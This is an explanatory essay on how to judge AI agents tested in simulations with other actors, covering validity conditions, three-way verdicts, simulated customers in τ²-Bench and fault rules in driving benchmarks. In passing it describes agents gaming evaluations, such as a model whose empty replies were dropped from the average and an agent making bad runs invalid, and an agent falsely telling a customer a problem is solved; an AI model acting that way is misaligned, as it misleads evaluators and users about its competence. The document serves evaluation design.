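# Success criteria for AI agents tested in simulations with other actors

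## The agent under test, the other actors and the verdict

Developers often test AI agents in simulated worlds that contain other actors, such as a customer with a complaint, a rival negotiator, the traffic around a self-driving car, or other AI agents. The result depends partly on what those actors do. To learn something about the agent, testers therefore have to decide what counts as success and what the other actors must do for the result to be valid.

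*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty in simulated phone-support calls, where a language model plays the customer and operates a mock phone. In one call, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent cannot operate the phone itself, so it has to get the customer to turn airplane mode off and reseat the card. At the end, a program checks only whether the service status reads "connected". Suppose the agent correctly asks the customer to reseat the card, but the customer restarts the phone instead and reports that there is still no signal. The agent assumes the card has been reseated and moves on to other remedies, and the call ends with the phone still without service.

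Perhaps the agent is poor at guiding people, and a better one would have asked whether the card had really come out. Or perhaps the agent made no mistake, and the language model playing the customer failed to follow the agent's guidance as instructed. The phone ends up in the same state either way. This example is invented, and the only simulator errors that Barres and colleagues found in their phone-support runs were calls ended too early, but both kinds of failure occur in practice. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a manual review of 45 failed support runs with simulated customers, which attributed 48.9% of the failures to the agent. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted failures in a similar test by whether the agent, the customer or the test software was to blame. The customer was to blame for 21% of failures when real people played the role, and for 9%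 to 94% when it was simulated, depending on the simulator. At the upper end of that range, a developer learns almost nothing about the agent from a count of failures.

### Terms

The *agent under test* is the one system that the evaluators judge. Driving researchers call it the ego vehicle. Evaluators choose what counts as part of the system. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large general-purpose model inside a control loop, with a memory, tools it can call and checkers that vet an action before it takes effect, and recommends evaluating all of these together. On that view, the same model with different tools is a different agent. Evaluators can also judge a single component. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared driving planners, which are programs that choose a path for the car. It gave every planner the same controller to turn the path into motion,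 so its verdicts concern only the planners.

*Other actors* are all the simulated people, vehicles, programs and AI agents that the evaluators do not judge. They can take actions of their own. In the phone test, the customer can call 30 functions and the agent can call 13, but only the agent gets a verdict.

A *scenario* is the specification of a situation: the setting, the starting state, the agent's task and the intended behaviour of the other actors. A *run* is one playing-out of a scenario from start to end. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, write a run of a driving simulation as two rules that operate at every time step:

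- next state of the tested car = *p*(map, everything so far)
- next state of the other cars = *q*(map, everything so far)

Here *p* is the driving policy under test and *q* is the simulator that moves everyone else. Each responds to what the other has just produced, so after a few steps the scene depends on both, and any score computed from it measures the pair. The simulator's effect on the score can be large. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a support agent built on GPT-5.5 fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, and the mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

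A *verdict* is the judgement on one run. It needs three possible values: pass, fail and *invalid*. A *validity condition* is a requirement that the other actors or the simulator must meet for a run to count as evidence. A run is invalid if breaching a validity condition could have changed the result.

A *metric* is a measurement, such as the smallest distance between a robot and a pedestrian during a run. A *criterion* is a condition on that metric, such as the robot staying out of the pedestrian's intimate space, and the *threshold* is the number in that condition. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, put intimate distance at 0.45 metres. Some metrics already include a threshold. To count how often a robot "fails to progress", researchers must decide how little movement, over how long, is a failure,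 and Francis and colleagues ask them to report such numbers with their results.

The choice of criterion can reverse a ranking even when the runs and the metrics stay the same. Peng and colleagues scored each drive on measures including safety, comfort and efficiency. Their lenient criterion requires only a total score above zero, which a drive can't get if it has a severe collision or leaves the road. Their strict criterion requires every core sub-score to exceed 0.5. On the harder of their two scenario sets, Diffusion-Planner met the lenient criterion in 84.19% of scenarios, against 79.41% for PlanTF, a competing planner. But PlanTF met the strict criterion more often, in 67.28% of scenarios against 64.70%.

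An *outcome criterion* concerns the final state of a run, or an event during the run, regardless of who caused it. The check for "connected" is an example. A *conduct criterion* concerns what the agent itself did. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and persuading, the other by making threats. Both meet the outcome criterion of winning the discount, so only a conduct criterion could distinguish them.

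### Kinds of other actor

The simplest kind of other actor is a recording. In the simulator behind *DriveMLP* (2026), the surrounding cars follow the paths that real cars once took, whatever the tested car does. *DriveMLP* replays traffic this way because it rewards the learning car for staying close to the recorded human driver's path, which makes sense as a reference only while the other cars also follow the recording. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that also replays its traffic, lists realism, repeatability and efficiency among the advantages.

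A replayed car repeats its recorded movements and cannot respond to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the recording. With replayed traffic, the tested car was in at least one collision in 83.46% of them. They chose departures that would force other cars to react, so the figure does not estimate the collision rate in ordinary tests, but it does show how badly replay can fail when the agent behaves differently from the driver it replaced.

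Actors that follow hand-written rules react only to situations the programmer anticipated. Much driving research uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and from the distance and speed of the car ahead. A car using this formula brakes for the car in front but does not make room for one coming from the side. At a junction, Peng and colleagues saw such a car take the right of way as if the tested car were not there. They also replaced the agent with a recording of a human driver. The same recording scored 75.86 among rule-driven cars and 94.25 among cars driven by a learned model. Part of that gap probably arises because the recording cannot adapt to changes in the scene. The simulation with the learned model, nuPlan-R, replays the recorded movements of all but the most closely involved cars, so the scene stays closer to the one the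 human faced.

Simulated pedestrians vary in the same way. In the robot benchmarks that Francis and colleagues reviewed, some pedestrians replay real footage and some are cylinders that move along preset curves. Others follow collision-avoidance rules, and one simulator, HuNavSim, adds rules for people who are curious, fearful or aggressive towards the robot.

Learned models train on recordings of real traffic and predict what each car would do next in the current scene. The cars they control can yield, change lanes or nudge around an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, replayed cars caused an average of 0.98 collisions with the tested car per scenario. The best learned model reduced this to 0.14 and the worst to 0.62. These models do poorly when the tested car behaves unlike anything in the recordings, which is a problem because a new driving system may do that.

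A language model playing a role can respond to any text it receives, including a question that nobody foresaw. It is given written instructions for its role, which in the phone test include the reason for the call, what the customer knows, and when to regard the problem as solved. The model must treat everything else as unknown and may operate the phone only when the agent asks.

A model playing the user can fail to keep to its part. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) examined 137 runs, out of 500, in which a simulated user had failed to carry out its workflow. Half of the errors were what the paper calls goal drift, in which the simulated user skipped a step, turned to a fallback too early or took tasks out of order. The assistant it was talking to picked the right tool 99.98% of the time. In the study by Kantharuban and Mueller, one simulated shopper opened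 by announcing that it would act as though at a Linux terminal, then asked for a biography of a figure skater. But serious lapses can also be rare. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026), another customer-service benchmark, found errors that could defeat even a correct agent in only 4 of 194 runs.

Evaluators can also fill the scene with copies of the tested system. Copies can respond to whatever the agent can respond to, and they share its habits, so they may coordinate with it better than different systems would. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues provides only an analogy. When a model called SMART drove every car, including the one in the agent's place, the surrounding cars caused 0.0125 collisions with that car per scenario. The rate rose to 0.1419 when the car in the agent's place followed an independent path. When one model controls every car, its forecast of the tested car is sure to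 come true. Separate copies have no such guarantee, and the independent paths were likely to cause conflict, so copying alone would probably make less difference than these figures suggest.

### Writing a scenario down

Research on social robot navigation, the study of robots that move among people, has a standard form for specifying a scenario, which Francis and colleagues call a scenario card. The card contains metadata that identify the scenario, a definition of what happens in it, and a usage guide for scoring it. Their worked example is FRONTAL APPROACH, in which a robot and a person meet head-on.

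| Part | Field | Entry for FRONTAL APPROACH |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Description | Robot and human come towards each other where there is room to pass |
| Metadata | Scientific purpose | Encounters with few pedestrians, indoors or outdoors |
| Definition | Geometric layout | A space wide enough for both |
| Definition | Intended robot task | Get from one side to the other |
| Definition | Intended human behaviour | Walk the opposite way |
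| Usage guide | Success metrics | Success rate; absence of collisions |
| Usage guide | Quality metrics | Comfort; politeness |
| Usage guide | Ideal outcome | The robot goes round the human in an acceptable way |
| Usage guide | Failure modes | The robot hits the human, or does not get out within the time limit |
| Usage guide | Labelling criteria | The two face each other; they are moving closer at the start; there is enough clearance to pass |

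The card specifies a task for the robot and metrics for whether it succeeds. It specifies only an intended behaviour for the human, with no metrics, so a pedestrian who stops abruptly in the middle of the corridor has not failed, even if the robot then runs out of time.

Labelling criteria decide whether a run counts as a FRONTAL APPROACH. The three on this card concern the layout and the opening moments, so a run still counts if the pedestrian turns round halfway. Whether such a run is usable depends on its purpose. Francis and colleagues want field studies to include it, because people do stop to answer the phone. In a laboratory experiment, they write, both parties need to attempt the crossing. A researcher collecting demonstrations for a robot to imitate may discard any run in which either party fails to get across.

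A badly chosen labelling criterion can distort the results. For an intersection scenario, Francis and colleagues suggest requiring that the robot pass within two metres of the human. If a robot kept three metres away to give the human room, that good run would not be counted. It seems safer to base such criteria only on the setting and the other actors.

Eight guidelines accompany the card. Designers of a new scenario should state its research context, the robot's task, the intended human behaviour and the success metrics. Evaluators should cover the field's common scenarios, allow for the full range of behaviour that can occur, and check that a scenario brings out the behaviour they want to study. The last guideline is to publish the scenario as a card. Scripting an encounter loosely enough to allow natural variants makes it harder to repeat, so for experiments the card has an optional playbook,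 a script for the human participants that can include variants such as travellers in a hurry.

None of the eight guidelines calls for checking in each run that the human kept to the intended behaviour. The phone test also lacks this check. Its task file gives the customer's instructions and lists the two repairs the customer should carry out, but whether a run passes depends only on the phone's status.

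### What a verdict has to settle

A fault in another actor does not by itself clear the agent. Kantharuban and Mueller classed one run as the agent's failure even though the simulated shopper kept switching identities, which was not part of its role. The agent had accepted one of the switches and disclosed the orders on a second person's account.

A verdict on the agent therefore has to answer three questions:

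1. Did the others behave as specified? If they did not, and this could have changed the result, the run is invalid.
2. Could the agent have succeeded? In a *solvable scenario*, some course of action open to the agent would meet the criteria.
3. Was the failure its own? An *attributable failure* is one that a *reference agent*, a model of competent behaviour in the agent's place, would have avoided in the same situation.

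## Separate conditions for the agent and for the other actors

To check whether the other actors behaved as specified, evaluators need a list of requirements for them, separate from the agent's criteria. Let A stand for "the other actors and the simulator kept to their specification in this run", and G for "the agent met its criteria". In the phone-support test, A requires, among other things, that the customer operates the phone only when asked, reports truthfully what it shows, and stays on the line until the signal is back. G requires that the service status reads "connected" at the end.

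### Why an implication is not enough

Computer scientists call this way of splitting a specification *assume-guarantee* reasoning. It is used in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from a written specification. The engineer lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the controller, and the software looks for a controller that delivers all the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) writes this objective as A ⇒ G, meaning that the assumptions imply the guarantees.

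An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. That suits an engineer, who cannot promise that a lift will stop at the right floor if somebody has cut the power. It does not suit a tester. If the simulated customer hangs up after one sentence, A is false, so "A implies G" is true and the agent passes without having done anything. A three-way rule withholds judgement in such runs:

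| Did A hold? | Did G hold? | Pass if A implies G | Three-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Yes | No | Fail | Fail |
| No | Yes | Pass | Invalid |
| No | No | Pass | Invalid |

The two rules can give quite different results. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran 342 retail conversations in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the family of tests that includes τ²-Bench. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 played both the agent and the customer, and 279 conversations passed. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the 63 failures, attributing 23 to the agent, 36 to the customer and 4 to the test framework. Under G alone, the agent's pass rate is 81.6%. "A implies G" counts the 40 failures attributed to the customer or the framework as passes, which raises the rate to 93.3%. The three-way rule counts those 40 runs as invalid, giving 279 passes and 23 failures.

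Some of those 279 passes may be undeserved, because GPT-5.6 Sol looked only at failures, and a breach can help the agent as easily as hurt it. Simulated customers in these tests have instructions to reveal information only as the agent asks for it, and a customer who reveals everything at once makes the task easier. So a breach of A should be able to void a pass as well as a failure, and evaluators who inspect only the failures will get an inflated score.

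Testers have to rewrite some assumptions before they can check them on a recording. GR(1), a class of specifications that synthesis software can handle fairly quickly, combines two kinds of condition. A safety condition requires that something never happens, for example that the customer never invents a reading from the phone, and any breach occurs at a definite moment. A Büchi condition requires that something keeps happening forever, for example that the customer keeps replying. No finite recording can show a breach of a Büchi condition, because the next reply might have come a minute after the recording ended, so testers have to replace the condition with a deadline.

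### When the agent causes the breach

Suppose that A requires following cars to keep a safe distance, and G requires that the tested car has no collision. The tested car cuts in five metres ahead of another car and brakes. The driver behind can no longer keep a safe distance, so A is false, and under "A implies G" the tested car passes even if the two collide. This is a known problem in program synthesis, where a system can technically meet its objective by making its environment break the assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* supposes that the environment will satisfy its assumptions unless the system prevents it from doing so, and characterises the strategies that win without such prevention.

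The plain three-way rule works better than the implication in this case because it classifies the run as invalid, but it still doesn't fail the car. If evaluators discard invalid runs, an agent that makes its bad runs invalid ends up with a good score.

Yano and colleagues found a loophole much like this in the scoring of the original tests. The scoring code treated an empty reply or a garbled tool call by the agent as an infrastructure fault, retried up to three times, and then left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. Strong models rarely make these errors, and their scores hardly changed. Under the corrected rule, a run fails if the agent made the error and is left out of the average if the simulated customer made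 it.

When another actor breaches its specification, the synthesis paper suggests asking whether that actor could still have complied after what the agent did. The driver behind could not have, so the tested car fails the run. A customer who hangs up for no reason could have stayed on the line, so the customer is responsible for that breach.

Cases where the agent misleads the other actor are harder to judge, because the result depends on how A is worded. Say the SIM card is loose and the agent wrongly tells the customer to restart the phone. If A is "the customer reseats the SIM card", the customer violates A by following the bad advice, and the agent's own mistake voids the run. If A is "the customer does what the agent asks and reports the result", the customer has satisfied A and the agent fails, as it should. Barres and colleagues wrote their customer's instructions in this conditional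 form. It seems better in general, because a customer who knows only what the phone shows can't be expected to correct the agent.

An agent may also talk the customer into a breach, for instance by claiming that the problem is solved and the call can end while the phone has no signal. The customer had instructions to wait for the signal and could have refused, so applying the question about prevention puts the blame on the customer. But voiding the run would reward the agent's false assurance. The safest course is probably to fail the agent for the assurance itself, whatever the customer did next. The run should be void, however, if the agent asked an innocent question that happened to make the simulator depart from its script.

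### A test in which both sides hold tools

τ²-Bench grew out of τ-bench, an earlier test from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. In τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, only the agent can change anything and the customer only talks. Barres and colleagues added the telecom tasks, in which the customer has tools too, and called the arrangement dual control.

The paper describes the setup as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several players act on a shared world that each can see only in part. The world's state consists of the agent's database of customers and phone lines, the customer's mock phone, and a log of everything that has happened. On each turn, one player either sends a message or calls a tool. A reward function maps the state to a number between 0 and 1.

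The telecom tasks are combinations of small faults. Each fault has three sets of functions, which create it (turn airplane mode on), repair it (turn it off again) and check the result (the service status is "connected"). A generator produced 2,285 tasks by taking at most one fault from each of 15 groups, and Barres and colleagues used a balanced set of 114. For every task, software applied the repairs and confirmed that all the checks succeed after the last repair and not before. This proves that a solution exists (G can be achieved) if the customer makes the repairs that fall to the customer (A holds).

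τ²-Bench has five ways to check success. A task can compare the final database with the expected one, test particular facts about the final state, look for information that the agent had to pass on, apply a plain-language criterion to the conversation, or look for specific actions. The telecom tasks use only tests of the final state.

Barres and colleagues tried to make breaches of A unlikely rather than check A in each run. The customer learns about the phone only through tools, which return readable text such as a status bar, so the customer has less to invent. If the agent requests several actions at once, the customer must reply that it can do only one at a time.

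Some simulated customers are designed to be difficult. One persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and worries that a restart will delete photos. The librarian's anxious interruptions make the agent's task harder, but they don't count as errors by the simulated customer, because the specification calls for them. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

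OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. Its telecom score was 18 points higher when it controlled both sets of tools. Newer models have largely closed the gap. In tests by Yano and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 solved 99.4% of the telecom tasks in Japanese.

### Critical and benign errors

Barres and colleagues also measured how often the simulated customer made errors. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They checked whether each customer turn followed the general guidelines and the task's instructions, used tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. An error was *critical* if it made the task impossible to complete, and *benign* if the agent could still succeed.

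| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in telecom to the customer's tools. The difference in total errors is convincing (20 in retail, 8 in telecom), but the difference in critical errors (6 in retail, 3 in telecom) could easily be due to chance. The telecom tasks also differ from the others in ways besides the tools, so the comparison does not isolate the tools' effect.

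Most of the simulated customers' errors in retail were formatting mistakes, such as combining a message and a tool call in one turn. The critical errors mostly came from customers who ended the conversation too soon or left out a requirement. In one retail conversation, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the change. One airline customer had instructions to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but agreed to a search for other flights instead.

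In all eight telecom errors, the customer accepted the agent's offer of a transfer to a human but ended the call before the agent could make the transfer. This was critical only if the task called for a transfer, so a breach should void a run only if it could have changed the verdict.

Evaluators could test whether a simulator's error changed the verdict on a disputed run by replacing the faulty turn and letting the run continue. Barres and colleagues let reviewers make similar corrections while debugging their tasks, so that a conversation could continue after a passing error by the simulator. Because language models vary from run to run, an evaluator would need several continuations to be sure.

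It also matters whether the agent's mistake was already final when the customer broke its instructions. The retail policy lets the agent change the items in an order only once. If the agent submits the wrong item and the customer then hangs up too soon, the run still counts as a failure because the agent could not have corrected the mistake. In the telecom tasks, few mistakes are final, because only the end state counts and the agent can keep trying remedies. A customer who hangs up early there takes away the agent's chance to recover, so the run is invalid. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, reviewed τ-bench conversations by hand and found that simulated users typically strayed from their instructions in the later stages.

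For a run in which A failed, these cases suggest the following order of decisions:

1. If the agent left the other actor no way to keep to its specification, or brought about the breach by misconduct, the run is a failure.
2. If the verdict was already final when the breach occurred, it stands.
3. If the breach could not have changed the verdict, it stands.
4. In all other cases the run is invalid.

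### Error rates in later tests

The low rate in *τ-Knowledge*, 4 critical errors in 194 runs, comes from a test of banking support. Two annotators with customer service experience read two conversations for each of the test's 97 tasks. Errors counted as critical included invented identity details and contradictory demands.

The customer in *τ-Knowledge* follows conditional rules at the points that affect the verdict. If the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests express delivery. If the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model playing the customer improvises the rest. These rules make A easier to check because each has a trigger and a required response. They may also explain part of the low error rate, but *τ-Knowledge* also used a newer model to play the customer, and nobody has separated the two effects.

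Yano and colleagues report much higher rates. They tried three models as the customer and used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 23.9% of conversations had a critical error when GLM-5.2 was also the customer, and about 50% did with either of the other two. These figures probably overstate how many runs were spoiled. In the benchmark itself, with GLM-5.2 in both roles, only 85 of 834 runs (about 10%) failed for any reason. If the trial conversations were similar, most of those with a "critical" error must have passed. Either the errors were less harmful than "critical" implies, or some of them helped the agent.

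Changing the customer's prompt can raise the agent's pass rate even when the agent stays the same. In the Japanese test, most of the customer's failures came from ending the conversation too early, and the rule on when to end it appeared only in the general guidelines. Yano and colleagues tried giving the customer these guidelines in English, with an added instruction to speak Japanese. In the retail tasks with GLM-5.2 as the agent, failures due to the customer fell from 36 to 12, and passes rose from 279 to 305 out of 342. The team still kept the Japanese guidelines because they wanted the whole test to be in Japanese.

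### When a model plays the whole environment

The simulator can break the specification even when the simulation has no customer. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 tasks from 100 kinds of professional work, such as emergency triage and train dispatch. A language model simulates the entire workplace. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes the response from a description of the starting state and the rules. It tracks the state only through the text of the conversation so far.

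Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. The agents were the same each time, so the simulator must account for the drop. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues had screened the tasks for solvability with Gemini 3 Flash. They advise repeating the screening whenever the simulator changes.

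To show what went wrong, the paper compares three pairs of runs by one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that the agent's strategy was correct in all of them. That conclusion holds for a product return, where GPT-5.2 worked out that the 30-day return window had expired and refused the return, although the task did not include that check.

The other two examples are less clear. In one, set in an emergency department, the agent had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent used one of those. The agent would probably have passed if GPT-5.2 hadn't invented the rooms, but the vacated room was free and the agent had been instructed to use it. The run shows a fault in the agent, though in a different scenario from the one intended.

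According to the printed record of a ticket handover, the agent asked the simulator, GPT-5.2, for staff of tier 3 and above. The right specialist was tier 2, so going by that record, the mistake was in the agent's request, although the simulator had supposedly dropped the specialist from the list in error. In the successful run, the agent had asked for tier 2 and above. To judge whether the simulator responded correctly, an evaluator has to compare each response with the specification and with the agent's request.

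Hu and colleagues also deliberately added faults to the simulator, by default two per run, each lasting two tool calls. Nine models averaged 67.5% without faults, 62.6% with open errors such as timeouts, and 53.4% with silent errors such as a list cut short. To the agent, a list cut short on purpose looks the same as one cut short by mistake. But the planned fault is temporary, so an agent that asks again gets the full list, whereas a mistake by the simulator may never go away. In this test, A therefore has to specify which faults may occur and that a retry clears them.

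Planned misbehaviour can include lying. In one *τ-Knowledge* task, the bank's system shows that a disputed transaction is still under review, but the customer then claims that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. These are valid failures because the false claim is part of the test.

### Scores for the test itself

Petri, a tool for testing how language models behave in risky situations, scores the quality of each test separately. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company.

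A Petri test involves three models, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*. The *target* is the agent under test. The *auditor* receives a short description of a situation and acts it out by writing the target's system message, playing the user and making up any tool results. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach, and the target won't remember the previous attempt. After the conversation, the *judge* reads the transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10, each with a written justification.

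Some of the scores concern the target, such as how far it flattered the user, and others concern the test. The score *auditor_failure* marks tests in which the auditor did not carry out a valid scenario, *stuck_in_loops* marks conversations that kept repeating themselves, and *scenario_realism* rates how plausible the situation looked. Meridian Labs advises users to check these test scores before they trust the scores for the target. In effect the test scores measure A, and users who want to declare runs invalid must choose the cut-offs. The same judge scores both the target and the test, so a single misreading of the transcript can distort both sets of scores.

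A judge can also decline to give a verdict. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a life-simulation game about a family of five whose characters are controlled by language models. For each of 32 criteria, such as whether a character responds sensibly to an insult, the judge answers pass, fail or insufficient. It should answer "insufficient" if the character's response is missing, ambiguous or only partly visible, or if the judge itself prompted the right answer. A character therefore doesn't fail the insult criterion if nobody insulted it.

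An "insufficient" run differs slightly from an "invalid" one. In many insufficient runs, no one broke a rule, but the family's day was uneventful. Judges that read recordings of ordinary play could give a pass or fail in only 54% to 56% of cases, and in about 20% of cases about conflict. Ryu and colleagues therefore made the judge a family member in the game who creates the situation being tested. This judge gave a pass or fail in 92% of cases. Its answers matched human labels in 70% of cases, compared with 33% and 40% for the two judges that only read recordings. It may have given a pass or fail more often partly because of its prompt. The prompt includes an instruction for the final scorer to answer "insufficient" when evidence is ambiguous, and another to pick the closer of pass and fail when evidence is weak.

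### What the other actors should not know

An actor that knows the pass criteria can give them away. If the simulated customer had the list of repairs, it might ask whether to take out the SIM card, and the agent would pass without having diagnosed anything. *τ-Knowledge* warns that many user simulators unintentionally act as oracles because their prompts lead them to reveal what is going to happen. Its own test limits the risk with conditional rules that tie what the customer says to what the agent has just done.

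The simulated customer needs its own goal and a sign that it is time to stop. In the phone test, that sign is the signal in the status bar. It is almost the same as the pass criterion, but a real customer would see it too, and it doesn't hint at the fix.

In other tasks, the customer wants the opposite of what the agent should do. One airline customer in the Japanese test falsely insists that a flight was cancelled and demands compensation. The agent should check the claim and refuse, but a small model, gemma-4-E2B, granted a voucher for 15,000 yen. A customer who knew that refusal was the correct outcome might give up after the first no, and the test would then not measure whether the agent keeps refusing under pressure.

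An actor whose job is to bring out a particular behaviour, such as Petri's auditor or the family member in the life-simulation game, can't be kept ignorant of what it is looking for. Ryu and colleagues rely on rules instead. The judge's character must not reveal the criteria, teach the right answer or perform the tested behaviour itself. Another model checks each planned move and can send it back up to six times. For example, if the criterion is whether Jiyeon keeps the child Minjun safe, the judge's character may tell her that Minjun is reaching for the big kitchen knife, but it may not tell Minjun that the knife is dangerous, because that is the response being tested in Jiyeon. The final scorer doesn't count anything the judge's character said or did as evidence for a pass.

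## Judging what happened and judging what the agent did

If the other actors kept to their specification, the verdict depends on G, the agent's own criteria. These can be outcome criteria, such as a run without a collision, or conduct criteria, such as the agent giving way at a junction.

### Four cases

Suppose a self-driving car has to turn out of a side road into traffic. The outcome criterion is that it joins the main road without a collision. The conduct criterion is that it waits at the line until it can pull out without forcing anyone to brake hard.

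| Case | What happens | Outcome criterion | Conduct criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct, good outcome | The car waits for a long gap and joins the traffic | Pass | Pass |
| Good conduct, bad outcome | The car waits at the line and a van runs into the back of it | Fail | Pass |
| Bad conduct, rescued | The car pulls out in front of a lorry, whose driver brakes just in time | Pass | Fail |
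| Bad conduct, bad outcome | The car pulls out in front of a lorry, which hits it | Fail | Fail |

Outcome and conduct criteria disagree when another driver causes a crash even though the car drove well, or prevents one after the car drove badly. How often this happens depends on how the other drivers behave. Suppose the car pulls out too early in 10 of 100 runs. If the simulated drivers brake in time in nine of those 10, the test records one crash. If the traffic replays a recording and never brakes, the test may record 10. A conduct criterion would count 10 faults in both tests because the car drove the same way.

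### The case for outcomes and the case for conduct

People care about outcomes. A customer calls support to get a working phone, and a passenger wants to arrive unhurt. An outcome criterion also lets the agent use a method nobody anticipated, and it is often easy to check because a program can compare the final database with the expected one. Checking conduct requires either hand-written rules or a judge that reads the whole transcript.

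An agent also can't easily meet an outcome criterion just by looking careful. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, a widely used test for driving planners, and found that its metrics reward conservative driving. A planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person. Under nuPlan's rules a stationary car is never to blame for a collision, so a car that never moved would never be at fault. It would still score zero, because nuPlan also has an outcome criterion that gives zero to any car that makes too little progress towards its destination.

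An agent should be judged by its conduct, on this view, because it controls nothing else and because it will probably act in similar ways with its next partner. A support agent that grants refunds without checking eligibility does no harm in a test where every customer is eligible, but it will lose money once an ineligible customer asks for a refund. Conduct can also vary with the partner, and an agent may behave well with patient customers and badly with rude ones. Even so, an evaluator can usually predict how the agent will handle the next customer better from its conduct than from a result that the last customer helped to produce.

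A conduct criterion can also use evidence from runs in which nothing went wrong. nuPlan measures time to collision, which is how soon the tested car would hit something if both kept their speed and heading. It computes this only for things the tested car should be watching: whatever is ahead, cross-traffic, and vehicles alongside when the car is changing lanes or in an intersection. Time to collision is worth 5 of the 16 points in the weighted part of the score, so a car that gets too close but is otherwise perfect scores 11/16, or about 0.69, even if the other driver prevents the crash.

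### Fault rules for collisions

Criteria for judging an agent's conduct are most developed for collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a driving test that runs the same planner in several kinds of traffic. Its rule for assigning fault, adapted from nuPlan's, is based on the positions and movements of the two parties when they touch.

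| At the moment of contact | How the program recognises it | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The tested car is stationary | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | Yes |
| Contact from the front | The other vehicle is within a 60° cone ahead, and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| Contact from the rear | The other vehicle is within a 30° sector behind | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |
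| Contact from the side | Any remaining case | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Any contact | Yes |

The program detects a lane change only if the car overlaps two or more lanes on the map and is also drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its heading. Distelzweig and colleagues require both so that a car on a curved or narrow road is not wrongly blamed.

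Other versions of the rule assign fault differently. The original nuPlan rule never penalises the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind, and neither does *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving situations. For side contact, the tested car is at fault under *nuReasoning* if it has left the drivable area or spans several lanes. Suppose the tested car is driving straight ahead astride a lane line when another car hits its side. It is at fault under *nuReasoning* because it spans two lanes, but not under BehaviorBench, because it was not drifting.

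The rule for pedestrians and cyclists is the harshest because drivers owe particular care to people whom a car can easily kill. But in BehaviorBench, the pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded paths. If the car stops where the recorded driver did not, a cyclist may ride into the back of it, and the car is at fault under the rule as stated. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists also replay recordings, but a stationary car is not at fault when one runs into it. That seems fairer as long as they can't react to the car.

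#### From fault to score

BehaviorBench turns each run into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − at-fault collision) × (1 − off-road) × goal reached × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

The first three factors are each 0 or 1. Alignment is the share of time that the car points along its lane, and centring is how close it keeps to the middle. For a drive with 0.90 for comfort, 0.96 for alignment and 0.80 for centring, the bracket comes to 0.18 + 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.90. The car scores 0.90 if it reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. If it causes a collision, the first factor is 0 and so is the score, whereas with a plain average, smooth driving could make up for the collision.

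nuPlan also multiplies, but it has a middle setting. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian gives zero, while one with a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score.

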